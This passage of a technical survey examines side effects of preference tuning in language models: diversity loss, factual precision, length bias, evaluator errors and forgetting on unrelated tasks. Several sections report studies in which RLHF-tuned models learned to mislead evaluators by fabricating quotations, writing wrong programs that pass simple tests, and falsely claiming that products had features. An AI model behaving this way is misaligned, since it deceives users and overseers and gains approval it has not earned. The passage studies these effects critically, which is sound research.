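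Stories have no correct answer, so no such division is possible for them. The effective number of distinct stories per prompt fell from 6.9 to about 2.6 in both Think and Instruct, yet a language model judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Someone reading a single story would benefit, but someone asking for ten would mostly get variations on two or three.

### What the remedies cost

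Slocum and colleagues propose Soft Preference Learning, which gives the two parts of the KL penalty separate weights, α for entropy and β for staying close to the reference model. Its ideal policy is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y)/α)

Setting α = β gives ordinary RLHF or DPO. Raising α to 1 makes the policy match the labelers' preferences in the 60–40 example, even if β stays at 0.1. The ratio α/β works like a sampling temperature applied to whole answers instead of one token at a time, so changing it doesn't change which answer is most probable.

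Under the formula, a high α could also lower quality, because it weakens the reference model's bias against bad text along with its bias toward common answers. At α/β = 10, an answer that is a million times less likely than another under the reference model becomes only about four times less likely, before accounting for rewards.

Slocum and colleagues tested the method on a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model with β = 0.1 and α/β between 1 and 11. They paired each of three diversity measures with each of three quality measures. The method gave a better trade-off than DPO with a higher sampling temperature on all nine pairs, and it also beat more refined sampling methods on six. Quality still fell as α grew, and the best results came at α well below 1. The text remained mostly readable even at the highest settings, unlike text from DPO at high sampling temperatures.

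In a separate experiment on mathematics, ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On the hardest school-level problems, Soft Preference Learning outperformed it by 10% when the model had 128 attempts at each problem. The extra diversity helps if someone can check many attempts, but it lowers the chance that a single attempt is right.

GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward instead. Their method raises the reward of good answers that the reference model rarely gives, so that all good answers become equally likely. If the reference model gives two equally good answers 90% and 10% of the time, the rarer one needs an extra reward of β·ln 9, or 0.22 at β = 0.1. They report more diversity with no loss of quality. However, the method needs a threshold for what counts as good. If a flawed reward model scored bad answers above the threshold, the method would boost them too, and it would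 boost the rarest ones most.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, which makes the policy's probabilities proportional to the rewards. This suits tasks where an outcome with a reward of 2 is twice as good as one with a reward of 1. It is harder to apply to a reward model trained on comparisons, because the zero point of its scores is arbitrary, yet adding a constant to every score would change the policy.

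*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adds a bonus for novelty during training. The method produced more varied answers than ordinary RLHF at the same β, and the reward model's score did not fall. But training maximizes that score, so it is weak evidence that people would find the answers equally good.

Developers can also select preference pairs with diversity in mind. Karouzos and colleagues list this among the proposed remedies but didn't test it on Olmo 3. They themselves recommend drawing SFT data from more teacher models, which they expect to slow the loss of diversity but not necessarily to change its final level.

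## Factual accuracy and the errors of human evaluators

Unlike a loss of diversity, a factual error shows up in a single answer, so labelers can penalize it, but only if they have the time and knowledge to find it. A labeler comparing two biographies of an obscure chemist may have a few minutes and no way to confirm where she studied, and will probably judge them by how detailed and confident they sound. The reward model then learns to favour detail and confidence, and tuning produces more of both, whether or not the added details are true.

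### What an unchecked claim is worth

Suppose that each claim in an answer adds one point to its score, unless the labeler catches the claim as false, in which case it costs three points. If a claim is true with probability p and the labeler catches a share v of false claims, adding the claim changes the score on average by

1 − 4·v·(1 − p)

If the labeler catches every false claim, a claim is worth adding only if it is more than 75% likely to be true. If the labeler catches half of them, the threshold falls to 50%. If the labeler catches less than a quarter, every claim is worth adding. At a catch rate of 10%, even a claim that is certainly false gains 0.6 points on average.

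An answer's factual precision is the share of its claims that are true. Tuning lowers precision when the claims it adds are less likely to be true than the ones already there. The number of true claims can rise at the same time, so a longer answer may be more informative but less reliable.

### How much of the reward is length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain in reward comes from longer answers. They tuned seven-billion-parameter LLaMA models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for RLHF. The preference data came from human judgments of long answers (WebGPT), votes on technical answers (Stack) and automatically generated dialogue comparisons (RLCD).

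| Dataset | Tokens per answer, before and after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate over SFT, learned reward and length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100, 230 | 2% | 58%, 56% |
| Stack | 203, 257 | 53% | 58%, 59% |
| RLCD | 59, 94 | 27% | 63%, 64% |

For the third column, the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after tuning. On WebGPT, nearly all of the gain disappeared. This result is based on few comparisons, because tuned and untuned answers rarely had similar lengths. But even in a run with a stronger KL penalty and shorter answers, only 15% of the gain remained.

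For the last column, the researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that scored an answer only on how close it came to a target length. Language model judges rated the resulting policies about as highly as the ones trained on the learned reward. Length alone doesn't fully explain this result. Picking the longest of eight SFT answers on WebGPT gave longer text than the length-only policy, but those answers won only 48% of the time. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty kept the length-only policy from repeating itself and led it to produce more descriptive text.

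Raising the penalty coefficient from 0.04 to 0.12 cut the average WebGPT answer from 230 to 120 tokens, but RLCD answers stayed about the same length. A stronger penalty therefore doesn't reliably keep answers from getting longer, although two strengths are too few to show how length varies with the penalty.

The WebGPT reward model predicted the human choice 61.5% of the time, and its scores correlated with answer length at 0.72. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the training data so that longer answers no longer won more often, its accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to guessing. The model had apparently learned little about these answers apart from their length. However, the researchers didn't check any facts in the answers, and a longer answer to an open-ended question can be better.

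### Factual precision after PPO

In *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization of RLHF*, Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023) tested the factual accuracy of several versions of a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model by asking them for biographies of 183 people. They scored the biographies with FActScore, which splits a text into single claims and gives the share that a language model with access to reference material judges to be true.

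Another team trained one PPO model by updating all of its weights. Sun and colleagues trained the others with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, in this case about 0.2% of the model's size. The values in the last two columns below are approximate because they were calculated by multiplying the average number of claims by the average precision.

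| Model | Claims per biography | Precision | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 19.3 | 39.7% | 7.7 | 11.6 |
| PPO, all weights | 37.1 | 34.5% | 12.8 | 24.3 |
| PPO with LoRA, KL penalty | 26.7 | 39.4% | 10.5 | 16.2 |
| PPO with LoRA, Jensen–Shannon penalty | 30.7 | 38.2% | 11.7 | 19.0 |
| PPO with LoRA, no penalty | 33.9 | 38.4% | 13.0 | 20.9 |

Training all weights with PPO added about 18 claims per biography, and only about 29% of them were true, compared with 40% of the claims in the SFT biographies. With LoRA, between 36% and 39% of the added claims were true, so precision barely fell. Every model made about one claim per six or seven tokens, so the added claims came from longer answers.

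Length can't explain the whole difference between the two kinds of training. The LoRA model without a penalty made nearly as many claims as the fully trained model but was four points more precise. Sun and colleagues suggest that LoRA itself limits the damage by leaving most of the model unchanged. But because they lacked the hardware to train all the weights themselves, the models they compared also differed in other ways, such as the number of training steps. The fully trained model had the equivalent of about 40 of their steps, whereas they reported win rates for their own models after 100.

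In comparisons scored by language model judges, the fully trained model and its closest LoRA counterpart beat an older OpenAI model at nearly the same rate (46.7% and 47.5%). A developer who looked only at win rates would have missed the five-point difference in precision.

The study reports only one FActScore per configuration, so it doesn't show how precision changes as optimization increases. It did measure win rate at checkpoints between steps 20 and 180. Win rate rose sharply, peaked at a KL divergence of about 0.05 to 0.12 nats per token (10 to 24 nats for a 200-token answer), and then declined. Answers stopped getting longer at around step 100. If length were the main cause of the lost precision, precision should level off there too, but nobody has measured whether it does. The closest thing to a curve for factual accuracy comes from a ten-epoch DPO run by Huang and colleagues, in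 which trivia accuracy fell at every measurement while confident errors mostly rose.

### Rewards that target accuracy

*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) compares ordinary DPO with a factuality-aware version on seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Ordinary DPO often increased the hallucination rate, for example from 18.2% to 23.8% for Qwen2-7B and from 9.8% to 14.2% for Gemma-2-2B. The factuality-aware version reduced it from 29.0% to 15.4% for LLaMA-3-8B and from 42.4% to 8.4% for Qwen3-8B, though Qwen3-8B also became slightly less helpful. The same basic method can therefore raise or lower accuracy, depending on which preferences it learns from.

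*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses reinforcement learning with an all-or-nothing reward. An answer earns the reward only if a check against retrieved documents finds no incorrect content, so padding an answer with extra claims lowers its chance of being rewarded. If each claim has an independent 90% chance of being true, an answer with ten claims is free of errors 35% of the time, and one with 20 claims only 12% of the time. Models trained this way hallucinated less and learned to abstain when uncertain. When the reward was instead a general quality score from a language model judge, the hallucination rate in long answers rose to 65.4%.

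The researchers stopped training whenever a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any test of general usefulness. This limit protects other abilities, but it leaves the effects of stronger optimization untested. A policy could eventually earn the reward for factual accuracy by declining to answer most questions.

A falling error rate can also be misleading. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) tracks factual errors over training steps in models that apply a written moderation policy. The error rate fell, largely because the models wrote less and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. The training was not preference tuning, but any measure of errors per answer has the same weakness. Evaluators can detect the problem by also counting the claims, as FActScore does.

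Objective rewards don't guarantee accuracy either. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) finds that models trained to reason at length, such as DeepSeek-R1, hallucinate much more on three tests than counterparts such as DeepSeek-V3. In 200 sampled cases, most errors came from faulty reasoning steps. The paper suggests that rewarding only the final answer leaves those steps unscored. In some pairs, the reasoning model was trained with SFT on long reasoning instead of reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

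### Wrong answers that evaluators accept

FActScore counts errors but doesn't show whether people notice them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge answers that models gave before and after PPO, on tasks with known correct answers.

In the first task, a reading comprehension test, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one policy with a reward model built for this task and another with a general reward model based on user preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. They recruited 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question and could consult the passage.

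The second task was programming. In a pilot study, evaluators usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so in training a program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests in the dataset and 0 otherwise. Ten students with Python experience then had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

Each evaluation covered 250 questions. The evaluators didn't know which model had written an answer and earned more for correct judgments.

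| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The share of correct answers hardly increased in any of the three settings, so most of the extra approval did not reflect more correct answers. The last column uses only questions that both models answered wrongly, which rules out the explanation that the tuned model failed on different questions. Lack of effort by the evaluators doesn't explain the result either, since they used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions for both models and spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

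The untuned reading model often made its errors easy to spot. It invented irrelevant evidence, or switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The tuned model's arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, it fabricated a quotation with economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. In programming, the tuned model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, which made them harder to read. Evaluators wrote tests instead, and the wrong programs often passed all of them.

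As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with true correctness as the reward. Correctness improved, and the models' wrong answers misled people much less often. The problem therefore seems to come from flaws in the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

The study compares only two checkpoints, one before PPO and one after, so it shows an effect but no curve.

### The challenge to the result

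Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that flaws in the training setup caused much of the effect. The code truncated the reading passages to a few hundred tokens, and by GPT-4o's estimate 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the passage. The policy usually couldn't determine the right answer and the reward model couldn't identify it, so the main thing the policy could learn was to argue persuasively.

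Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model. In roughly the original setup, the reward again rose while accuracy slipped, and the policy chose the same letter for about 98% of questions. They then switched to Llama 3.1, had the model reason before answering, and gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the new model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text was not the only cause of the original decline.

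*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes the training curve. Accuracy starts at 36%, which doesn't match the 49% given elsewhere. It dips during the first 75 steps, while the model learns the new answer format and sometimes runs out of space, and ends at 70% after 536 steps.

The same version includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who say that truncation is common in popular training software and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to read it. The second point justifies a weak reward model, but the people in their study could at least consult the passage, so the reward model had less information than the evaluators it was supposed to represent.

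The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF would leave reading accuracy flat. It provides less evidence about persuasion because it didn't repeat the human study. Wrong answers could become more convincing even as they become rarer. If the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 47% to 70%, as in the original study, but accuracy also rose from 49% to 72%, the share of all answers that were both wrong and accepted would fall from 24% to 20%.

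The programming result is also hard to interpret. A correct program always passes the two easiest tests, so under the ideal RLHF policy, correct programs should become more common as the pass rate rises, but they hardly did. Chandna and colleagues found that the training code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might explain both the lack of progress and the dense code. They didn't rerun this experiment.

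### Satisfaction and usefulness over a training run

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tracked a similar divergence throughout training. Their models advised shoppers who could see the prices of three products but not all of their features. A shopper who needed a television with 8K resolution, for example, might have to ask the model which ones had it. A larger language model played the shopper, bought a product and compared pairs of conversations, and the researchers trained the advising models on its preferences.

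They measured usefulness separately. A purchase that lacked the required feature scored −1, no purchase scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on its price. In a PPO run on a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, satisfaction rose steadily while usefulness fell sharply and ended below zero, which means the average shopper would have done better to buy nothing. The same pattern appeared in restaurant recommendations and course advice.

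Training on ratings that simulated shoppers gave after buying a product and learning whether it suited them increased both usefulness and satisfaction. A study of 200 people compared an ordinary DPO model with one trained on these later ratings. The two models received almost the same immediate ratings, 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once people learned what they had bought, their rating of the ordinary model fell to 2.65, while their rating of the other was 3.71. With the ordinary model, 64% of people regretted their purchase, compared with 23% with the other.

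In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues used models from this project to study what had gone wrong. They gave the model product information that listed a feature as present, listed it as absent or gave no value for it. After RLHF, the share of cases in which the model claimed the product had the feature rose from 20.9% to 84.5% when the value was missing, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when the feature was absent. If the three conditions are equally common, the share of claims that matched the model's information fell from 71% to 44%.

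They also tested whether the model still represented the facts accurately. Their "bullshit index" is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between the probability the model assigns to a statement in a multiple-choice question and whether it asserts that statement to the shopper. An index near 1 means that the model's assertions hardly depend on those probabilities. The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF. The researchers conclude that the model still represented the truth reasonably well but had stopped reporting it. The index would also rise if a model asserted nearly everything, so the increase could reflect either indifference to truth or a strong bias towards good news.

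The tuned model also paltered more, meaning that it made true statements that create a false impression. In a regression on shoppers' outcomes, the loss associated with paltering grew from 0.49 to 0.89 on the usefulness scale. Misleading language increased much less on two broader sets of prompts. A language model labelled the answers, and human annotators hardly agreed with one another about which ones were misleading, so these counts are less reliable than the shopping results.

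The shopping task makes the problem unusually easy to produce, because the shopper can't check a feature before rating the advice and always likes good news. The decline in usefulness shows what can happen when raters can't check what they're told, but not how often ordinary preference data has this flaw or how strong it is.

### When evaluators' errors grow with optimization

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses what a fixed rate of evaluation errors does to training. It considers an evaluator who approves or rejects each answer, and defines J as the share of right answers approved minus the share of wrong answers approved. Under GRPO, an algorithm that scores several answers to the same prompt relative to one another, the share p of wrong answers changes at the rate

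−η · J · p²(1 − p)² / σ(p)

where η sets the learning speed and σ(p) is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, wrong answers eventually disappear, and errors in the evaluation only slow this down. If J is zero, training has no consistent direction. If J is negative, wrong answers take over.

When half of all answers are right, J equals one minus twice the evaluators' error rate. Accuracy in Wen and colleagues' reading task was close to half, so we can use this formula to estimate J. It fell from about 0.18 to 0.04 with the general reward model and from about 0.14 to −0.17 with the task-specific one. The evaluators judged the finished models and didn't supply the rewards during training. But if a developer used labels from these evaluators to continue training the model tuned with the task-specific reward, they would reward wrong answers more often than right ones.

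Evaluators can make more errors without becoming less careful. In the earlier worked example, persuasive but flawed answers started at 1% of all answers. An evaluator who accepts these and rejects every plainly flawed answer would at first accept 5% of flawed answers. That share would rise to 51% at a tilt strength of t = 1 and 95% at t = 2, because tuning removes the errors that the evaluator can see and leaves the others.

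The effect of further optimization depends on how persuasive errors score relative to right answers. If both receive the same passing score, the ideal policy keeps them in their original ratio. In the example, flawed answers would then level off at about one in 81 rather than vanish, as the two-outcome theory predicts. If persuasive errors score higher, as they do in the original example, they eventually dominate.

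*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tests the pass-or-fail case with coding rewards that let some wrong programs through but still separate right from wrong on average. The share of wrong programs that passed stayed flat in two families and declined slightly in the third. Training for twice as long didn't change the flat result. In one run, though, nearly half of the reward given by mistake went to programs with real bugs, mostly on certain predictable tasks, which the averages don't show.

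Human preferences are riskier than pass-or-fail tests in this respect, because a confident, detailed error can score higher than a correct answer that admits uncertainty. If J declines gradually during training, the formula implies that accuracy will rise more and more slowly, level off when J reaches zero and then begin to fall slowly. Although J = 0 is a sharp boundary in the theory between eventual success and eventual failure, a developer watching accuracy would see no sudden drop when training crossed it.

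## Losses on unrelated tasks

Preference tuning can also lower scores on tasks that the preference data never included, such as translating a sentence or finding a date in a passage. This loss, called the alignment tax, is a case of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network gets worse at old tasks while training on a new one. Much of the best evidence on forgetting comes from training on tasks with checkable answers, and may not apply to preference tuning.

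### How a change spreads to other tasks

Because a language model uses the same weights for every prompt, training on one kind of prompt can worsen its answers to another. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, measured this interference in a small image classifier. They trained it to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then continued training on digits alone. At each step, they compared the weight update with the direction that would increase the error on clothing fastest. Updates that changed the digit answers more tended to point further in that direction.

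Tuning can also make a model less likely to answer in the format that another task needs. In reading comprehension tests such as SQuAD, the correct answer is a few words from the passage, and replies are scored by their overlap with it. Suppose the correct answer is "1889" and a tuned model replies "The tower opened to the public in 1889." The usual scoring ignores articles and punctuation, which leaves six words, one of which matches. Precision is 1/6 and recall is 1, so the F1 score, which combines the two, is 0.29. The model loses 71 of 100 points on this question although its answer is correct.

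Translation scores are also sensitive to format. They measure how closely the output's word sequences match a reference translation, so an added introductory sentence lowers the score. Multiple-choice tests are usually less sensitive to format, because researchers can compare the probabilities of the options directly.

### Lost ability or a changed default

If a few worked examples in the prompt restore a score, the model still has the ability but no longer shows it by default. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies suggesting that a carefully chosen prompt or a little retraining can bring back abilities that seemed lost. A safety-tuned model can also lose points by refusing questions it could answer.

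Chen and colleagues used SFT to train models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and then compared the models' answers to general requests with GPT-4's. The win rate of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 41.6% to zero, and that of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 36.5% to 0.4%. When the models were trained on the same puzzles with reinforcement learning instead, their win rates were 42.0% and 34.6%. The SFT models had probably started to answer every request as if it were a puzzle, since two epochs of arithmetic are unlikely to erase a model's general knowledge, but we can't confirm this from the win rates alone.

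Shenfeld and colleagues looked for deeper changes by comparing how the original and tuned models internally represent random Wikipedia paragraphs. Their measure is close to 1 if both models represent the same paragraphs as similar. It was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT, for models with about the same accuracy on the new task. SFT therefore seems to have changed more than the answer format. But a model's representations can change without the model losing an ability, and in the image classifier, changes in internal activations explained only about half of the variation in forgetting.

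If tuning has only changed the model's default behavior, a developer can correct it with a better prompt, but restoring a lost ability requires more training or a return to earlier weights.

### The InstructGPT regressions

InstructGPT scored lower than the original GPT-3 on four public tests: SQuAD and DROP (reading comprehension), HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text) and French-to-English translation.

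Ouyang and colleagues' remedy was to mix updates on pre-training text into the reinforcement learning. This adds a third term to the RLHF objective:

γ · E[ln π(z)]

where z is a piece of pre-training text and γ sets the weight of this term. Mixing in these updates reduced the losses on all four tests and raised HellaSwag above GPT-3's score. The other three scores remained below GPT-3's.

A larger KL penalty worked less well and didn't fully restore the SQuAD and DROP scores, even at 100 times the default β. Using GPT-3 instead of the SFT model as the reference model gave similar results.

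A plausible explanation is that the penalty acts only on the prompts used for RLHF, where it directly opposes the reward, and affects performance on the reading tests only through the shared weights. Pre-training text contains many passages like those in the tests, so training on it protects that performance more directly and interferes less with the reward. However, Ouyang and colleagues chose γ partly by its effect on SQuAD and DROP, so the recovery on those two tests may overstate how well the method protects other abilities.

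### Test scores as the reward rises

InstructGPT's results compare finished models, while Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, tracked scores during training. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, on chatbot conversations and then tuned it on Anthropic's dialogue preference data.

Their main method was rejection sampling fine-tuning, which uses best-of-n sampling for training. In each of ten rounds, the current model generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model selected the best answer to each prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those answers.

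As the reward rose, reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP) and French-to-English translation kept getting worse. In the same training run, accuracy on a group of multiple-choice tests, which Lin and colleagues call common sense, first rose and then fell. Test format could explain part of the difference, because the reading comprehension and translation scores depend on the wording of the answer. It is a less natural explanation for the later fall in multiple-choice accuracy.

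Lin and colleagues also tested PPO with penalty coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. A larger penalty reduced the losses but also the reward. They couldn't usefully test a penalty below 0.05 because the model broke down before reaching its highest reward. It suddenly refused to answer or wrote incomplete sentences, and the reward dropped. A developer would notice this training failure immediately, but the gradual loss of reading comprehension is easier to miss because the reward keeps rising.

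For DPO, they measured the loss on held-out preference pairs every half epoch for up to three epochs. The loss was lowest after one epoch, but the reward was slightly higher after half an epoch. They used the one-epoch model for comparison.

Rejection sampling had a consistently better trade-off between reward and test scores than DPO. Lin and colleagues caution that this comparison is unfair to DPO, which doesn't optimize the reward model's score. They also describe DPO as having a smaller alignment tax than other methods, which is compatible with the worse trade-off if DPO's test scores fell less but its reward also rose much less. Rejection sampling also used a learning rate ten times higher, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

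### Averaging the weights before and after tuning

Lin and colleagues compared several ways to reduce these losses, including early stopping, penalties on changes to the weights and low-rank adaptation. All of them also reduced the reward. Nearly all did worse than simply averaging the weights of the models before and after preference tuning:

θ_avg = (1 − α) · θ_before + α · θ_after

At α = 0 this is the earlier model, and at α = 1 it is the fully tuned one.

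Averaging can give a good trade-off because the tuned model is usually near a peak in reward, where small changes to the weights have little effect on reward. The other test scores are not at a peak there, so they may start to recover with even a small change. Suppose, for illustration, that the share of the reward gain kept is α(2 − α) and the share of the test loss that remains is α. At α = 0.8, the model keeps 96% of the gain and recovers 20% of the loss; at α = 0.5, it keeps 75% and recovers half.

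Lin and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on a simplified classifier. Each model relies on n features, of which n₀ are common to both, and each feature fails with probability p. Averaging combines the two sets, and the accuracy of the averaged model depends on

√2 · (1 − p) · n / √(n + n₀)

For a single model, the corresponding value is (1 − p)·√n. Averaging the models is equivalent to doubling n if they share no features, and has no effect if they share all of them. It also has no benefit if the two tasks have nothing in common.

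The researchers expected tasks to have the most in common in the layers closest to the input, which process basic properties of words. When they averaged only the first eight of the model's 26 layers, both the reward and the test scores improved. The same happened with DPO and PPO. This supports the idea that layers contribute differently to the alignment tax, although the theory covers a one-layer classifier, not a language model.

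Lin and colleagues then developed a version that chooses a separate α for each of three blocks of layers, and applied it to Zephyr-7B-β, a published DPO model. Reading comprehension rose from 37.5 to 38.9, translation from 36.6 to 37.2, and the win rate against GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3%. Common sense barely changed. The gains are small and reported without error bars, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't eliminate the alignment tax.

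They recommend α = 0.2, at which they saw smaller losses and no reduction in reward. By their formula, this keeps only a fifth of the change that preference tuning made to the weights. It would be surprising if so small a change kept the full reward, and the result would make more sense if 0.2 were the weight on the earlier model. A developer should test several values before adopting 0.2.

Averaging also compared well with mixing in pre-training data. Lin and colleagues added up to four times as much pre-training text as alignment data, or about 1.6 billion tokens. Mixing did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation. The added text was at most about 0.13% of the model's pre-training data (the paper says 0.03%), so it may have contained too little that was relevant to some abilities. Ouyang and colleagues had also tuned their own mixture on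 reading comprehension.

### Forgetting and KL on the new task

Lin and colleagues plotted test scores against reward, which doesn't show how far the policy had moved. Shenfeld and colleagues propose a rule based on that distance, but it concerns fine-tuning on a new task with correct answers, not preference tuning.

Their rule uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction from the RLHF penalty:

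K = E_x[KL(π_ref ‖ π)]

The average is over prompts x from the new task and the original model's answers to them. K therefore rises when the tuned model stops giving answers that the original model gave, a change that the usual KL largely misses. Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting follows a quadratic curve, a + b·K + c·K², with a, b and c fitted to the data.

They tested the rule most thoroughly on the image classifier. Its new task was to tell even digits from odd ones, and any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so models could give very different answers and be equally accurate. They trained classifiers with SFT and reinforcement learning at 15 learning rates and measured how much accuracy each classifier lost on clothing. The table shows how well a quadratic fit to each measure explained the variation in forgetting.

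| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL over the original model's answers | 0.96 |
| KL over the tuned model's answers | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between answer distributions | 0.80 |
| Change in the weights (three measures) | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations (two measures) | 0.52 to 0.55 |

The usual KL divergence, computed on the tuned model's answers, predicted forgetting almost as well as K. Both predicted it much better than measures of how far the weights had moved.

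An experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues suggests that the distance itself matters, not just the training method. Suppose that for a picture of an even digit, the original classifier gives each of the five even labels 18% and the odd labels 10% in total. The nearest distribution that is always correct gives each even label 20%, and is only 0.11 nats away in the usual direction. Training the classifier to answer "0" for every even digit also makes it always correct, but moves it 1.71 nats. When the researchers used SFT with labels from the nearest correct distribution, the classifier forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning.

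For language models, they trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and measured forgetting on six other benchmarks, including general knowledge, coding and following instructions. The quadratic explained 71% of the variation. They attribute the rest to measurement noise, noting that the fit's errors average zero. But this is true of any least-squares fit with a constant term, so it doesn't rule out other causes, such as differences between tasks.

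With this rule, developers could monitor K during training instead of testing every ability the model might lose. But Shenfeld and colleagues leave open why a larger distance causes more forgetting, and they caution that the rule may not hold for much larger models.

### A test with four language models

Chen and colleagues checked the rule in separate experiments, also with correctness as the reward. They trained four Llama and Qwen models on following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown puzzles, and measured the average loss on other tasks. SFT uses correct answers from a much larger Llama model, Self-SFT uses correct answers from the original model, and GRPO is reinforcement learning. Each cell gives K, estimated from 100 examples, followed by the average loss in percentage points.

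| Model and training task | Self-SFT | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 52.4, 6.9 | 61.1, 26.2 | 2.6, 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 39.3, 34.6 | 48.4, 28.9 | 4.1, 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 796.7, 25.3 | 1,254.7, 24.2 | 70.6, −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 25.0, 3.0 | 47.8, 6.2 | 1.5, 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 3.0, 14.0 | 9.2, 11.9 | 0.4, 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1, 19.5 | 846.6, 29.5 | 34.9, 0.9 |

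In every row, GRPO had both the lowest K and the smallest loss, as the rule predicts. But of the two kinds of SFT, the one with the higher K had the smaller loss in four of the six rows. The correlation between K and the loss was 0.52 across all models, methods and tasks.

That figure is a harsh test of the rule, because it pools tasks with very different scales of K and assumes a straight line. K is much higher on Countdown than on the other tasks, possibly because Countdown's answers are longer. But comparing tasks also shows that no single threshold for K is safe. Qwen lost 14 points at K = 3.0 after Self-SFT on MMLU, while Llama lost nothing at K = 70.6 after GRPO on Countdown. K seems useful for comparing very different training methods on the same task, but much less useful for predicting the size of a loss.

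Ouyang and colleagues' results also only partly fit the rule. A much stronger KL penalty should have kept InstructGPT closer to the reference model on the training prompts, but the reading scores never fully recovered.

### Training on the model's own answers

Chen et al. and Shenfeld et al. both think reinforcement learning caused less forgetting in these experiments because it trains on answers sampled from the current model (on-policy data), while ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains on answers from elsewhere. SFT on MMLU raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on that test by 11.1 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 38.5 points. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, raised the MMLU score by 14.6 points without lowering the other scores.

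Both teams tested other explanations. Chen and colleagues removed the KL penalty from GRPO, and forgetting hardly changed except when Llama models trained on IFEval. Models trained with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that doesn't compare answers with each other, also forgot little, although they learned less. Shenfeld and colleagues found that training on the current model's correct answers alone worked about as well as GRPO, so learning from wrong answers wasn't essential.

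Training data don't have to be completely fresh to limit forgetting. When Chen and colleagues generated new answers at the start of each epoch, SFT caused only mild forgetting or none, whereas SFT on answers written by the original model still caused severe forgetting.

Lin and colleagues' rejection sampling used almost the same procedure. It generated new answers in every round, but performance on reading comprehension and translation still fell steadily. PPO also trains on the policy's own answers, and it produced the regressions in InstructGPT. On-policy data therefore doesn't prevent an alignment tax in preference tuning.

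The type of reward is one likely reason for the difference. When answers are graded only as right or wrong, the always-correct policy nearest to the original model keeps only that model's right answers. If 30% of the original model's answers were right, this policy's KL divergence from it is ln(1/0.3), or about 1.2 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, reinforcement learning converges to this policy. A learned reward model has no such end point, because some other answer can usually score a little higher, so the policy can keep changing. Lin and colleagues also used an older model and different tests, so the reward may not account for the whole difference.

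In a simulation with simple probability distributions, Chen and colleagues found that on-policy training left old behaviour almost intact when the target behaviour was close to the starting point, but began to erase the old behaviour as the target moved further away.

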